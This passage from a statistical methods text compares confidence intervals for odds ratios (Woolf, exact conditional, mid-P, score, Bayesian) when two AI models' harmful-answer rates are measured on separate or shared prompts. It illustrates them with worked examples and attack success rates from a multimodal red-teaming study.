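| 8% and 2% | 100 | 4.26 | 13% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
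| 90% and 5% | 10 | 171 | 74% | 97.3% | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 100 | 111 | 90% | 92.3% | 19% | 90.3% |

In the first two rows, the convention for empty cells raises the Woolf interval's coverage slightly, but coverage would exceed 95% without it. This also holds for all 13 pairs of rates that Agresti lists for 10 per group. When both rates are 10%, 58% of tables have an empty cell, but coverage among the rest is still above 99.9%. So empty cells don't explain why the interval is conservative at moderate odds ratios.

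At extreme odds ratios they explain most of it. In the third row, the interval misses one time in ten when the formula gives an answer. In the fourth, Woolf's interval contains the true odds ratio too rarely even with the convention, and its coverage without the convention is very low. Selection is part of the cause. If B's true rate is 0.1%, B answers none of 100 prompts in 90% of tests. In the remaining tests, its observed rate is at least 1%, or ten times the true rate. With 10 answers from A and 1 from B, the interval runs from 1.4 to 88, below the true odds ratio of 111. When B answers once, the interval reaches 111 only if A answers at least 13 prompts.

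The first Woolf column shows how often the method will give a misleading interval to a tester who reports "no usable interval" whenever a cell is empty. The second is more accurate for someone who reads published comparisons, because that reader sees only the intervals that could be computed. A package that adds 0.5 only when a cell is empty, as DescTools does, uses Woolf's interval for some results and Gart's for others. When the rates are 10% and 0.01%, almost every test with 100 prompts has an empty cell, so the package would almost always return Gart's interval and almost always miss the true odds ratio.

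A similar choice, whether to count undefined intervals, has produced contradictory findings about the ratio of rates. The usual interval for that ratio, the Katz log interval, is also a Wald interval on the log scale, and it is undefined when either group has no events. Fagerland and colleagues find it quite conservative, whereas an earlier paper by Price and Bonett found coverage far below 95%. When Fagerland and colleagues left the undefined intervals out of the calculation, they got results like Price and Bonett's.

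### Two later papers that seem to disagree

*A New Confidence Interval for the Odds Ratio* (Zieliński, 2019) states that Woolf's interval covers significantly less than the nominal level and shows calculated coverage below 95% for groups of 60 and 70. This is hard to reconcile with Agresti's averages of about 97%. The paper notes that the interval does not exist when a cell is empty, but gives no rule for counting such tables in the coverage figure.

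Zieliński's result could depend on how tables with an empty cell are counted. Zieliński's model treats group A's true rate as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and averages coverage over those rates. With groups of 60 and 70, at least one cell is empty in 4.6% of tables when the true odds ratio is 1, and in about 13% when it is 10. If all of these tables counted as failures, coverage could be at most 95.4% and 87%, even if every interval that the formula can compute contained the true value. Computed intervals that miss the true value would lower both figures further. Counting the tables this way would be enough to produce the reported undercoverage, though Zieliński may not have done so. If these tables count as successes instead, the claim of undercoverage conflicts with the calculations of both Agresti and Fagerland and colleagues.

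Zieliński also objects that tables with the same estimated odds ratio can give different Woolf intervals. Results of 6 out of 60 against 14 out of 70 give 0.16 to 1.24, while 24 out of 60 against 42 out of 70 give 0.22 to 0.90, although the odds ratio is 0.444 both times. This objection is weak because the first table has a count of only 6, so it contains less information about the odds ratio and its interval should be wider. Zieliński's proposed interval uses only the group sizes and the estimated odds ratio, so it is the same for both tables. Its guarantee of at least 95% coverage applies to the average over A's rates, so coverage could be lower for a particular pair of low rates.

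The second paper appears to offer stronger opposing evidence because it is much broader. Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández (2019) compared 22 methods in *Two-tailed asymptotic inferences for the odds ratio in prospective and retrospective studies*, and none of the classic methods made their list of the best. They evaluated the test behind each interval, not the interval itself, by examining how the test performs for a range of hypothesized odds ratios. This is closely related to coverage because inverting a test gives an interval containing exactly the odds ratios that the test does not reject. If a test rejects a true odds ratio 3% of the time, the corresponding interval has 97% coverage at that odds ratio.

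The paper does not support the old claim that logit intervals cover too little. It calls Agresti's logit method acceptable when the odds ratio and the imbalance between the groups are moderate, but criticizes the interval as very wide. An interval that covered too little would more often be criticized as too narrow. The two methods ranked highest, one built on the likelihood-ratio test and one on an inverse sine transformation, both add 0.5 to all the data first, so they still give limits when a cell is empty. The paper is therefore a reason to look for a better method than the logit interval, but not evidence of low coverage.

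### The interval for a difference does cover too little

The Wald interval for the difference between two independent rates deserves the reputation for undercoverage much more than the logit intervals do. Fagerland and colleagues find that with 10 per group it covers the true difference 92% to 94% of the time in most situations, and less often when the rates are below 5% or above 95%. Its coverage is still quite a bit too low with 40 per group, and unequal group sizes make it worse. It generally comes close to 95% only at about 100 per group. For true rates of 8% and 2% with 100 prompts per model, exact calculation gives coverage of 94.4% for this interval and 96.9% for the two logit intervals.

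At lower rates the gap widens, again because of empty cells. If neither model answers anything, both estimated variances are zero, so the interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0 and misses any true difference. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 1% and each model gets 50 prompts. Neither model answers anything in 22% of tests, so coverage for the difference can't exceed 78%. Woolf's interval is undefined whenever a table has an empty cell, which happens in about 75% of tests, and the usual convention counts all of these as successes. Part of the contrast between the two methods therefore comes from how each handles results that provide almost no information about the comparison.

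Bowyer and colleagues did not test Woolf's interval, though a reader could easily conclude from their summary table that it performs poorly. The table marks methods "based on" the central limit theorem, including those that use the delta method, as failing to reach nominal coverage in small samples, and Woolf's interval is a delta-method interval. They simulated comparisons of two independently tested models, with 3 to 100 questions each, and found that the standard interval for the difference contains the true difference far less often than it should when there are few questions. They hold that the central limit theorem does not apply to the odds ratio, and for that measure they compared only an exact interval and a Bayesian one. Their delta-method example concerns the F1 score, which combines two measures of a classifier's accuracy.

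## Exact conditional intervals and other alternatives

The logit intervals treat the log odds ratio as normally distributed and need a special rule whenever a cell is empty. An exact conditional interval uses the true probabilities of the possible tables and needs no such rule. When B answers nothing, the interval has no upper limit. Exact intervals are wider, however, and statisticians have proposed several ways to narrow them. All the methods in this section still assume that each model received its own separate set of prompts.

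### Removing the unknown baseline rate

An odds ratio alone doesn't determine how likely a table is. An odds ratio of 4 could mean rates of 80% and 50%, or of 3.9% and 1%, and these lead to very different counts. Any calculation about the odds ratio therefore has to account for a second unknown, the baseline rate $p_B$.

Write $\omega$ for B's odds of answering and $\theta$ for the odds ratio, so that A's odds are $\theta\omega$. The probability that A answers $x$ prompts and B answers $y$ is then

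$$\binom{n_A}{x}\binom{n_B}{y}(1-p_A)^{n_A}(1-p_B)^{n_B}\,\theta^{x}\,\omega^{x+y}.$$

Now compare only tables with the same total number of answers, $t=x+y$. They all share the factor $\omega^{t}$ and the two powers of $1-p$. These factors cancel when one divides by the total probability of such tables, which leaves

$$P(x\mid t,\theta)=\frac{\binom{n_A}{x}\binom{n_B}{t-x}\theta^{x}}{\sum_i\binom{n_A}{i}\binom{n_B}{t-i}\theta^{i}}.$$

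This is the noncentral hypergeometric distribution, and the odds ratio is its only unknown. The numbers of prompts fix the row totals of the table, and conditioning on $t$ fixes the column totals. Repeating the test would usually give a different $t$, and Fagerland and colleagues note that hardly any real study fixes both sets of totals. The purpose of conditioning is to remove the baseline, which works for the odds ratio but not for the difference or the ratio of two rates.

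### Cornfield's two equations

In 1956 Cornfield turned this distribution into an interval. The lower limit $L$ is the odds ratio at which a result at least as high as the observed $x$ has a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit $U$ is the one at which a result at least as low has that probability:

$$\sum_{i\ge x}P(i\mid t,L)=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i\le x}P(i\mid t,U)=0.025.$$

In the invented test, A gives 8 of the ten answers. If the true odds ratio were 0.82, A would give 8 or more of the ten in 2.5% of tests. If it were 42, A would give 8 or fewer in 2.5% of tests. The exact conditional interval is therefore 0.82 to 42, which is wider than Woolf's interval of 0.88 to 20.6.

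When A answers 5 of 50 and B answers none, A gives all five of the answers. Solving the first equation gives a lower limit of 0.95. The second equation has no solution, because A can't give more than five of the five answers, so the sum is 1 for every odds ratio. The upper limit is therefore, correctly, infinity.

That interval still contains 1, even though A gave every harmful answer. If the models were equally likely to answer, all five answers would come from A in 2.8% of tests, just over the 2.5% allowed. With 25 or more prompts per model and equal numbers for each, an exact 95% interval can't exclude 1 unless the two models give at least six harmful answers between them, and tests of well-defended models often produce fewer.

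### What "exact" guarantees

Exact intervals are named for the exact probabilities used to compute them. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, stress that the nominal level is only a lower bound for the intervals' coverage, though some legal or regulatory settings require coverage of at least that level.

The excess coverage arises because counts are whole numbers. Suppose the true odds ratio is 4.26 and the models give ten answers in all. B then gives 5 or more of them with probability 3.0%, and 6 or more with probability 0.5%. Cornfield's method allows at most a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side, so on this side the interval misses only when B gives 6 or more. On the other side, B gives none of the ten with probability 10.5%, which is above the 2.5% limit, so the interval never misses there. In total, the interval misses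 0.5% of the time, although the method permits 5%.

Conditioning makes this worse because it leaves fewer possible tables. When the total is fixed at ten, there are only 11, compared with 10,201 when the total can vary. With so few outcomes, the method's error rate can rarely get close to the 2.5% allowed on each side. Agresti and Min add that when a parameter is very small or very large, an interval of this kind can miss in only one direction, so a nominal 95% interval then has coverage of at least 97.5%.

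### One two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests

Baptista and Pike's 1977 interval uses a single test at the 5% level, whereas Cornfield's limits come from two separate tests at 2.5% each. For each candidate odds ratio, the method adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one, and it keeps the candidate if the sum exceeds 5%. If no result in the opposite tail is that unlikely, the full 5% applies to the tail containing the observed result. For the invented test, the interval is 0.91 to 28.4, which has the same upper limit as Cornfield's 90% interval.

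The Baptista-Pike interval still has at least 95% coverage. In an example from Agresti and Min with 20 results and every row and column total equal to 10, it is about 10% shorter on the log scale than Cornfield's. However, the set of odds ratios that the test does not reject can have gaps, and the reported interval then has to span them. The method also no longer limits the error rate on each side to 2.5%. Many users read the upper end of a 95% interval as a bound with 97.5% confidence, which Agresti and Min warn is wrong for intervals built from a two-sided test. A tester who must show that a new model is not much worse than an old one needs such a bound, and should use Cornfield's limit or a one-sided bound.

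### Counting half of the observed table

The mid-P interval uses Cornfield's equations but counts only half the probability of the observed table in each sum. For the invented test, this gives an interval of 0.95 to 29.8. When one model gives 5 answers and the other gives none, the lower limit rises from 0.95 to 1.28, so the interval excludes 1.

Halving the observed table's probability removes the guarantee of at least 95% coverage, though Fagerland and colleagues report that coverage seldom falls below 95% and that the shortfall is usually small. Agresti (2001) considers adjustments of this kind sensible when the data are highly discrete. The same halving in the Baptista-Pike test gives an interval of 1.00 to 20.2 for the invented test.

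### Keeping the baseline and allowing for the worst case

An unconditional interval does not fix the total number of answers. Agresti and Min's version takes a candidate odds ratio, ranks all possible tables by how badly they fit it, and computes the probability of a fit at least as bad as the observed one. This probability depends on the baseline rate, so the method takes the highest value across all baseline rates. The candidate stays in the interval if that value is above 5%.

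Coverage is at least 95%, because the method allows for the worst baseline. The intervals are much less conservative than Cornfield's, since there are thousands of possible tables instead of a few. However, the method requires heavy computation and, again, doesn't limit the error on each side to 2.5%. The worst baseline may be one that the data nearly rule out, such as 50% for two models that refuse almost everything. Berger and Boos refined the method by searching only the baselines inside a very wide confidence interval, such as one at 99.9999%.

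### Score intervals

The score interval returns to the normal approximation but applies it differently from Woolf's. For a candidate odds ratio, let $m$ be the number of answers expected from A if that odds ratio were true and the row and column totals stayed as they are. The interval keeps the candidate if

$$(x-m)^2\left(\frac1m+\frac1{n_A-m}+\frac1{t-m}+\frac1{n_B-t+m}\right)\le 1.96^2.$$

The sum of reciprocals has the same form as Woolf's variance but uses expected counts instead of observed ones, so an observed zero causes no problem unless both models answer nothing or both answer everything. For the invented test, the interval is 0.99 to 18.1. When one model gives 5 answers and the other gives none, it is 1.39 to infinity. This method is Cornfield's approximation to the exact interval, without the continuity correction that makes the usual version too conservative. Its coverage fluctuates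 around 95% and is not guaranteed to reach that level.

### A trial in which the method decides

In the epinephrine trial, 7 of 34 children survived after the standard dose and 1 of 34 after the high dose. The doctors reported an exact interval of 1.0 to 397.0 and a p-value of 0.05. The table gives the intervals that Fagerland and colleagues calculated from the same counts, except for the last row, which comes from the score formula above.

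| Method | 95% interval | Contains 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Woolf | 0.99 to 74 | Yes |
| Exact conditional (Cornfield) | 0.97 to 397 | Yes |
| Baptista-Pike | 1.00 to 195 | Yes, just |
| Mid-P (from Cornfield's) | 1.19 to 200 | No |
| Baptista-Pike mid-P | 1.33 to 99 | No |
| Agresti-Min unconditional | 1.19 to 72 | No |
| Score | 1.26 to 56 | No |

The Baptista-Pike limit is exactly 1 because the groups are equal in size. At an odds ratio of 1, a 7–1 split and a 1–7 split are equally likely, so the p-value includes both and is 5.4%. Just below 1, the 1–7 split becomes more likely than the 7–1 split, so the p-value no longer includes it and falls to about 3%.

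The upper limits range from 56 to 397, and a doctor could learn little from any of them about how large the effect is. Whether the interval contains 1 depends on the method, so anyone who chooses the method after seeing the counts can also choose the conclusion. Using only methods with guaranteed coverage doesn't prevent this, because the Cornfield and Agresti-Min intervals both guarantee 95% coverage, but only Cornfield's contains 1.

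### Coverage and width compared

Agresti included several of these methods in the calculation with 10,000 random pairs of rates and 10 subjects per group. The last column below shows the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one, converted from the average log widths, for tables without an empty cell. The likelihood-ratio interval contains every odds ratio under which the data are at least a set fraction as probable as under the best-fitting one.

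| Interval | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 98.6% | 97.0% | 370 |
| Mid-P | 97.0% | 93.8% | 170 |
| Woolf | 97.7% | 94.1% | 94 |
| Likelihood-ratio | 94.4% | 83.6% | 125 |
| Score | 95.5% | 91.0% | 63 |

The exact interval is by far the widest. The score interval is the shortest, and its average coverage is closest to 95%. Woolf's interval is shorter than the mid-P interval here, although it covers the true odds ratio more often. This can happen because the widths exclude 2×2 tables with an empty cell, where Woolf's interval is infinitely wide and counts as covering the true value.

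The exact interval becomes less conservative only slowly as samples grow, and Fagerland and colleagues find it still quite conservative with 75 observations per group. They rate the Agresti-Min interval clearly the best of those with guaranteed coverage. Overall, they recommend the Baptista-Pike mid-P interval for all sample sizes because its coverage is usually a little closer to 95%, especially when the odds ratio is 5 or more or the groups are unequal. If neither is available, they suggest Gart's interval for odds ratios up to about 10, and Cornfield's only when guaranteed coverage is essential and the software offers nothing else.

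A more recent comparison favours the score interval. Wu and Vos (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Two Proportions*, calculated coverage for odds ratios between about 1/20 and 20. With 30 per group, the score interval had a median coverage of 95.2% and a range of 93.3% to 97.1%. Mid-P had a median of 95.6% and a minimum of 94.2%, while the exact interval had a median of 97.6%. The likelihood-ratio interval's coverage fell as low as 90.4%. Martín Andrés and colleagues ranked a likelihood-ratio method highly, but their version adds 0.5 to the data first.

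The lowest average rate in Wu and Vos's calculation with 30 per group was about 8%, and many safety tests fall below that. Exact calculation for two pairs of low rates, with 100 prompts per model, gives a different ranking:

| True rates | Exact conditional | Mid-P | Score | Woolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 2% | just under 99% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 90.8% | 92.3% |

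When the models' true answer rates are 8% and 2%, the choice between mid-P, score and Woolf hardly matters for coverage. At 10% and 0.1%, the score interval clearly covers the true odds ratio less often than its nominal level. If A answers 10 prompts and B answers one, the score interval ends at 68, well below the true odds ratio of 111, while the mid-P interval extends past 200. At 10% and 0.01%, Gart's coverage is practically zero, while the exact, mid-P and score intervals all cover about 99% of the time. B almost always answers no prompts at these rates, and all three intervals then have no upper limit. When one model may almost never answer, the mid-P interval is a safer approximation than the score interval.

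### Bayesian intervals from two beta distributions

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for each model's rate. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a model answers $x$ of $n$ prompts, the posterior for its rate is Beta$(1+x,\,1+n-x)$. One draws a few thousand pairs of rates from the two models' posteriors, computes the odds ratio for each pair, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the endpoints of the 95% interval.

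The invented test has posteriors Beta(9, 93) and Beta(3, 99), and the interval runs from about 0.96 to 17. The limits vary somewhat from run to run because the draws are random. With 2,000 draws, as in Bowyer and colleagues' sample code, the lower limit can land on either side of 1, so it is worth drawing far more. The same draws also give the probability that one model answers more often than the other, which a confidence interval cannot give.

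Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 result that the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, the test behind Cornfield's interval, equals a posterior probability under a very cautious prior. In the invented test, that prior adds one extra answer for B and one extra refusal for A. The probability that B really answers more often than A is then 5.0%, the same as the exact p-value. Under uniform priors it is 2.9%, close to the one-sided mid-P value of 3.0%.

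The uniform prior works poorly at very low rates. When A answers 5 of 50 prompts and B answers none, the Bayesian interval has an upper limit of about 270. The data alone put no upper limit on the odds ratio, so this limit comes from the prior, much as Gart's limit of 227 comes from the added 0.5. With true rates of 10% and 0.01% and 100 prompts per model, the Bayesian interval almost never contains the true odds ratio.

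### The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated evaluations. In each experiment, they drew 100 sets of true values from a prior. From each set, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They built intervals at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%, counted how often each contained the true value, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

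The paper's simulations of two independently tested models drew both true rates from the uniform distribution. For the odds ratio, the interval from Fisher's exact test contained the true value more often than its nominal level, especially with few questions, while the Bayesian interval's coverage stayed close to nominal at all four dataset sizes. The paper recommends the Bayesian interval for small datasets. An appendix on interval widths also includes bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data with replacement. Some of the bootstrap intervals for the odds ratio were around $10^{14}$ wide.

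The Bayesian interval's good result is partly due to the study's design. If the true rates come from the same prior that the analysis uses, a 95% credible interval contains the true value in 95% of cases on average, by construction. Bowyer and colleagues knew this and repeated the comparison with other distributions and with fixed rates, including one model at 95% and the other at 95%, 92% or 87%. If we count the opposite outcome, these become rates of 5%, 8% and 13%, which are all far above the 0.1% or 0.01% at which the uniform prior causes problems.

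Uniform rates also make empty cells rarer than they are in safety tests. In the simulation, the exact interval was infinitely wide in 43.5% of data sets with 3 questions, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. With 100 prompts and true rates of 8% and 2%, it would be infinitely wide about 13% of the time.

The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues leaves out Woolf's interval. They reason that the central limit theorem gives no interval for the odds ratio because the odds ratio is not a simple average, but the theorem and the delta method together give Woolf's interval. Their results support a Bayesian interval over the exact one at moderate rates, but don't show whether either is better than Woolf's.

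### Software, and p-values that contradict intervals

The exact conditional interval is the easiest to get, since it is the default in R's fisher.test and in SciPy. The mid-P interval, the default in epitools, is nearly as easy to get. SAS offers the mid-P interval alongside the exact and likelihood-ratio intervals, and StatsDirect's *Confidence Interval for 2 by 2 Odds* includes short R code that solves Cornfield's equations with or without the mid-P halving. The R package *exact2x2* has exact conditional intervals and unconditional ones based on the score statistic. Wu and Vos describe a quick way to calculate the score interval itself with R's built-in polynomial solver. No standard package included the Baptista-Pike mid-P interval when Fagerland and colleagues recommended it in 2011.

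The same program can report a p-value below 0.05 and a 95% interval for the odds ratio that contains 1. Fay (2026), in *exact2x2*, gives an example with 6 events among 18 subjects in one group and 12 among 17 in the other. For these data, fisher.test returns a p-value of 0.044 and an interval from 0.039 to 1.056. Both results are correct, but they use the tails differently. The interval is Cornfield's, which is calculated from one tail at a time. At an odds ratio of 1, the tail containing the observed table has a probability of 3.0%, more than the permitted 2.5%, so 1 stays in the interval. The p-value also includes the tables in the other tail that are no more likely than the observed one, which add only 1.3%, for a total of 4.4%.

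Fay (2010) explains that the most common exact test and the most common exact interval define "two-sided" differently, so they can disagree about whether an odds ratio differs from 1. Fay wrote *exact2x2* to provide tests and intervals that match. The two definitions agree when both models get the same number of prompts, because the distribution at an odds ratio of 1 is then symmetric. They can conflict when a tester compares a new result with a published one from a test of a different size, or drops some of one model's responses because the grader could not score them. Mixing methods can cause a conflict even with equal numbers. For 5 answers out of 50 against 0 out of 50, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.056, which is not significant at the 5% level, while the mid-P interval starts at 1.28 and so excludes 1.

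## Three odds ratios from the same set of prompts

The intervals described so far treat the two models' prompts as separate samples, but in the invented test both models received the same 100 prompts. Both models answered 1 prompt, only A answered 7, only B answered 1, and both refused 91.

An analyst can get three odds ratios from this paired table: 4.26, 7 and 13. Only 4.26 and 7 compare the models, each in a different sense, but 13 is the easiest to get by accident.

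### What each odds ratio measures

The marginal odds ratio compares the models' overall rates, 8% and 2%, and is 4.26. It doesn't depend on which prompts each model answered.

The within-prompt odds ratio compares the models' odds of answering the same prompt. Its estimate is the number of prompts that only A answers divided by the number that only B answers, 7/1 = 7. The 92 prompts where the models agree do not affect this estimate.

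The cross-product is 1 × 91/(7 × 1) = 13. Among the prompts that A answers, B answers 1 and refuses 7, so B's odds of answering are 1/7. Among those that A refuses, B's odds are 1/91. The cross-product is the ratio of these odds, so it measures how strongly the models tend to fail on the same prompts. It can't show which model is safer, because swapping the labels A and B leaves it at 13. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, correctly use it to set how strongly the paired outcomes in their calculations depend on each other.

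An ordinary odds-ratio function takes a table with one row per model. If a tester enters the paired table instead, the function returns the cross-product, or a conditional estimate close to it. It gives no error message, because both tables are just four counts. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) explains that users of the R package *exact2x2* have to set "paired=TRUE" to get the within-prompt odds ratio.

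### Why 4.26 and 7 can both be correct

Suppose that 84 of the 100 prompts are so weak that neither model ever answers them in practice. On each of the other 16, A answers with probability 50% and B with probability 12.5%, independently of each other. A's odds on such a prompt are 1 and B's are 1/7, so the within-prompt odds ratio is 7. The expected counts are then:

- both answer: 16 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 1
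- only A answers: 16 × 0.5 × 0.875 = 7
- only B answers: 16 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 1
- neither answers: 16 × 0.5 × 0.875 + 84 = 91

These are the counts in the invented test. The true odds ratio is 7 on every prompt where the models have a real chance of answering, but the true overall rates are 8% and 2%, which give an odds ratio of 4.26.

The 84 weak prompts cause the difference. On the other 16, A is expected to answer 8 and refuse 8, and B to answer 2 and refuse 14. Adding 84 refusals to each model divides A's odds of answering by 11.5 (from 8/8 to 8/92) but B's by only 7 (from 2/14 to 2/98). The odds ratio therefore shrinks from 7 to 4.26, although the comparison on each prompt is unchanged.

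Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. The difference in rates doesn't have it, since the difference is 37.5 percentage points on the 16 prompts and practically zero on the other 84, and averaging over all 100 gives the overall difference of 6 points. The ratio of rates is 4 both on the 16 prompts and overall. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give weights that turn the differences or ratios in subgroups into the overall figure, and show that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio. They also distinguish non-collapsibility, a mathematical property, from confounding, which is a bias. Confounding would arise if, for example, A got more of the effective prompts than B. Giving both models the same prompts prevents this, but their odds ratios are still non-collapsible.

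The effect can also occur without hopeless prompts or low rates. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example with two kinds of patient. Treatment raises the odds of the outcome from 1 to 5 for one kind and from 10 to 50 for the other, so the odds ratio is 5 for both. Over all patients, the average risks are 90.7% with treatment and 70.5% without, and the odds ratio is 4.1. However, *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) points out that if the odds ratio is 1 for every patient, the overall one is also 1. The marginal and within-prompt odds ratios are therefore both 1 when two models have equal odds on every prompt, but they can differ in size when the models' odds differ.

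The difference between the marginal and within-pair odds ratios depends on the table's cross-product. If the cross-product is 1, the models' answers are unrelated and the two odds ratios are the same. The guide *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* uses an artificial data set that comes close to this, with 20 patients responding to both treatments, 15 only to the active drug, 6 only to placebo and 5 to neither. Its cross-product is 1.1, its marginal odds ratio is 2.45 and its within-patient odds ratio is 2.5.

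### How much prompts vary in a red-teaming study

Real prompts vary a great deal in effectiveness, though they don't fall neatly into weak and effective groups. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 people write 726 adversarial prompts and sent each prompt to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. Annotators rated how harmful the responses were, and the study analysed their ratings with a logistic regression that gives each prompt its own baseline. On the log-odds scale, these baselines had an estimated variance of 3.67, or a standard deviation of 1.92.

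For a typical prompt, the regression estimates that GPT-4o has a 6.7% probability of giving a harmful response. If the prompts' baselines follow a normal distribution, as the regression assumes, this probability would range from about 0.2% to 75% across the middle 95% of otherwise similar prompts.

Kartsonaki and Cox (2020), in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, give an approximation for the marginal odds ratio that such a spread produces. With $\sigma^2$ as the variance of the baselines,

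$$\ln OR_{\text{marginal}}\approx\frac{\ln OR_{\text{within}}}{\sqrt{1+0.607^2\,\sigma^2}}.$$

For $\sigma^2=3.67$, the square root is 1.53. A within-prompt odds ratio of 7 has a log of 1.946, and dividing that by 1.53 gives 1.269, the log of a marginal odds ratio of about 3.6. In Kartsonaki and Cox's own example, where the probabilities are mostly between 60% and 90%, the divisor is only 1.04.

The formula replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and its constant, 0.607, works best for rates near 50%. Rates in safety tests are often far from that. With the same variance and a within-prompt odds ratio of 7, integrating over the logistic curve itself gives a marginal odds ratio of 3.4 when the two rates lie symmetrically around 50%, but 4.7 when B's overall rate is 2%. The odds ratio shrinks less at low rates because it is then close to the ratio of rates, which doesn't shrink.

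Van Doren and Ford's results show the same gap. In the table below, the marginal odds ratios come from the overall attack success rates, and the within-prompt ones from the regression's comparisons between models:

| Models compared | Attack success rates | Marginal odds ratio | Within-prompt odds ratio | Marginal, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% and 11% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
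| Qwen VL Plus and GPT-4o | 39% and 19% | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Pixtral 12B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 62% and 11% | 13 | 86 | 18 |

The formula accounts for most of the gap, but this is only a rough check. The regression also adjusts for factors such as the attack strategy, and it models individual ratings, with several annotators rating each response. Some of the 3.67 may therefore reflect annotators agreeing about a response rather than differences between prompts. Even so, reading the 86 as a comparison of overall rates would greatly exaggerate the difference between Pixtral and Claude.

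### The interval for the marginal odds ratio

Sharing prompts doesn't change the marginal estimate of 4.26, but it does change the standard error. Woolf's formula adds the variances of the two models' logits, which is correct only if the samples are independent. In general, the variance of a difference also has a covariance term:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell_A-\ell_B)=\operatorname{Var}(\ell_A)+\operatorname{Var}(\ell_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_A,\ell_B),$$

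where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the logits of the observed rates. To find the covariance, score each response as 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. On a randomly chosen prompt, the two scores have covariance $p_{11}-p_Ap_B$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both models answer. The observed rates are averages over $n$ prompts, so their covariance is this quantity divided by $n$. The delta method then multiplies by the slope of each logit, $1/[p(1-p)]$:

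$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_A,\ell_B)\approx\frac{p_{11}-p_Ap_B}{n\,p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

In the invented test, $p_{11}$ is 0.01 and $p_Ap_B$ is 0.0016. The covariance is 0.0084/(100 × 0.0736 × 0.0196) = 0.058. Subtracting twice the covariance lowers the variance from 0.646 to 0.530 and the standard error from 0.804 to 0.728. The interval becomes 1.02 to 17.7, which excludes 1. Woolf's interval, 0.88 to 20.6, is too wide because it ignores the pairing, and in this case it includes 1.

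Medical statisticians use the same formula for cross-over trials, in which every patient receives both treatments. Stedman, Curtin and colleagues credit it to Becker and Balagtas in their letter *Meta-analyses involving cross-over trials*, and correct a misprint in a 2002 article. The misprinted version leaves out factors of $n$, which makes the covariance term practically zero with the invented test's counts. Anyone who copied it would get Woolf's interval back and might conclude that pairing doesn't matter. In the letter's example, 20 patients took both a generic and a brand-name epilepsy drug. Two had uncontrolled seizures on both drugs, two on the brand-name drug only, and none on the generic only. The correlation is 0.67, and allowing for it reduces the variance of the log odds ratio from 0.87 to 0.31.

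The correlation in the invented test is weaker, at 0.22, and it rests on the single prompt that both models answered. With the overall counts fixed at 8 and 2, there are only three possible paired tables:

| Both answer | Only A | Only B | Marginal odds ratio and interval | Within-prompt odds ratio | Cross-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.26 (0.86 to 21.2) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 4.26 (1.02 to 17.7) | 7 | 13 |
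| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.26 (1.25 to 14.5) | infinite | infinite |

Whether the marginal interval contains 1 therefore depends on one prompt. If testers publish only the overall counts, readers cannot tell which of the three intervals is the right one.

In the first row, the models fail on different prompts, so the correlation is negative and the true variance is larger than Woolf's. An interval that ignores the pairing is then too narrow. The effect is tiny here because two models that rarely answer would seldom answer the same prompt by chance alone, which leaves little room for a negative correlation. It could matter at higher rates. If both models answered half the prompts but never the same ones, the standard error would be 41% larger than Woolf's. Testers could create a similar pattern by building a prompt set from some jailbreaks that had worked only on A and others that had worked only on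 B.

Positive correlation is more common. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models called directly with models running inside a scaffold, the software around a model in a deployed product. Its confidence intervals for differences between rates were wider when they assumed independence than when they came from a bootstrap that resampled whole test cases. It also reports odds ratios from a regression that adjusts for the model and the benchmark. Because of that adjustment, these odds ratios aren't marginal and shouldn't be expected to match one calculated from the overall rates. They aren't within-prompt either, because prompts in the same benchmark still differ from each other.

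The marginal odds ratio is also the right one for comparing a paired test with a test on separate prompts. *Meta-analysis combining parallel and cross-over clinical trials. II* makes this point about trials. Conditional odds ratios from cross-over trials can't be pooled with odds ratios from trials with separate groups. With the marginal odds ratio, the correlation affects only the variance, not the estimate. Including the covariance term doesn't correct for small counts, so the formula still divides by zero if B answers no prompts.

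### Why only discordant prompts count

For the within-prompt odds ratio, let $\omega_i$ be B's odds of answering prompt $i$, and suppose that A's odds are $\varphi$ times as high on every prompt. If the two models' answers to a given prompt are independent, then

$$P(\text{only A})=\frac{\varphi\,\omega_i}{(1+\varphi\omega_i)(1+\omega_i)},\qquad P(\text{only B})=\frac{\omega_i}{(1+\varphi\omega_i)(1+\omega_i)}.$$

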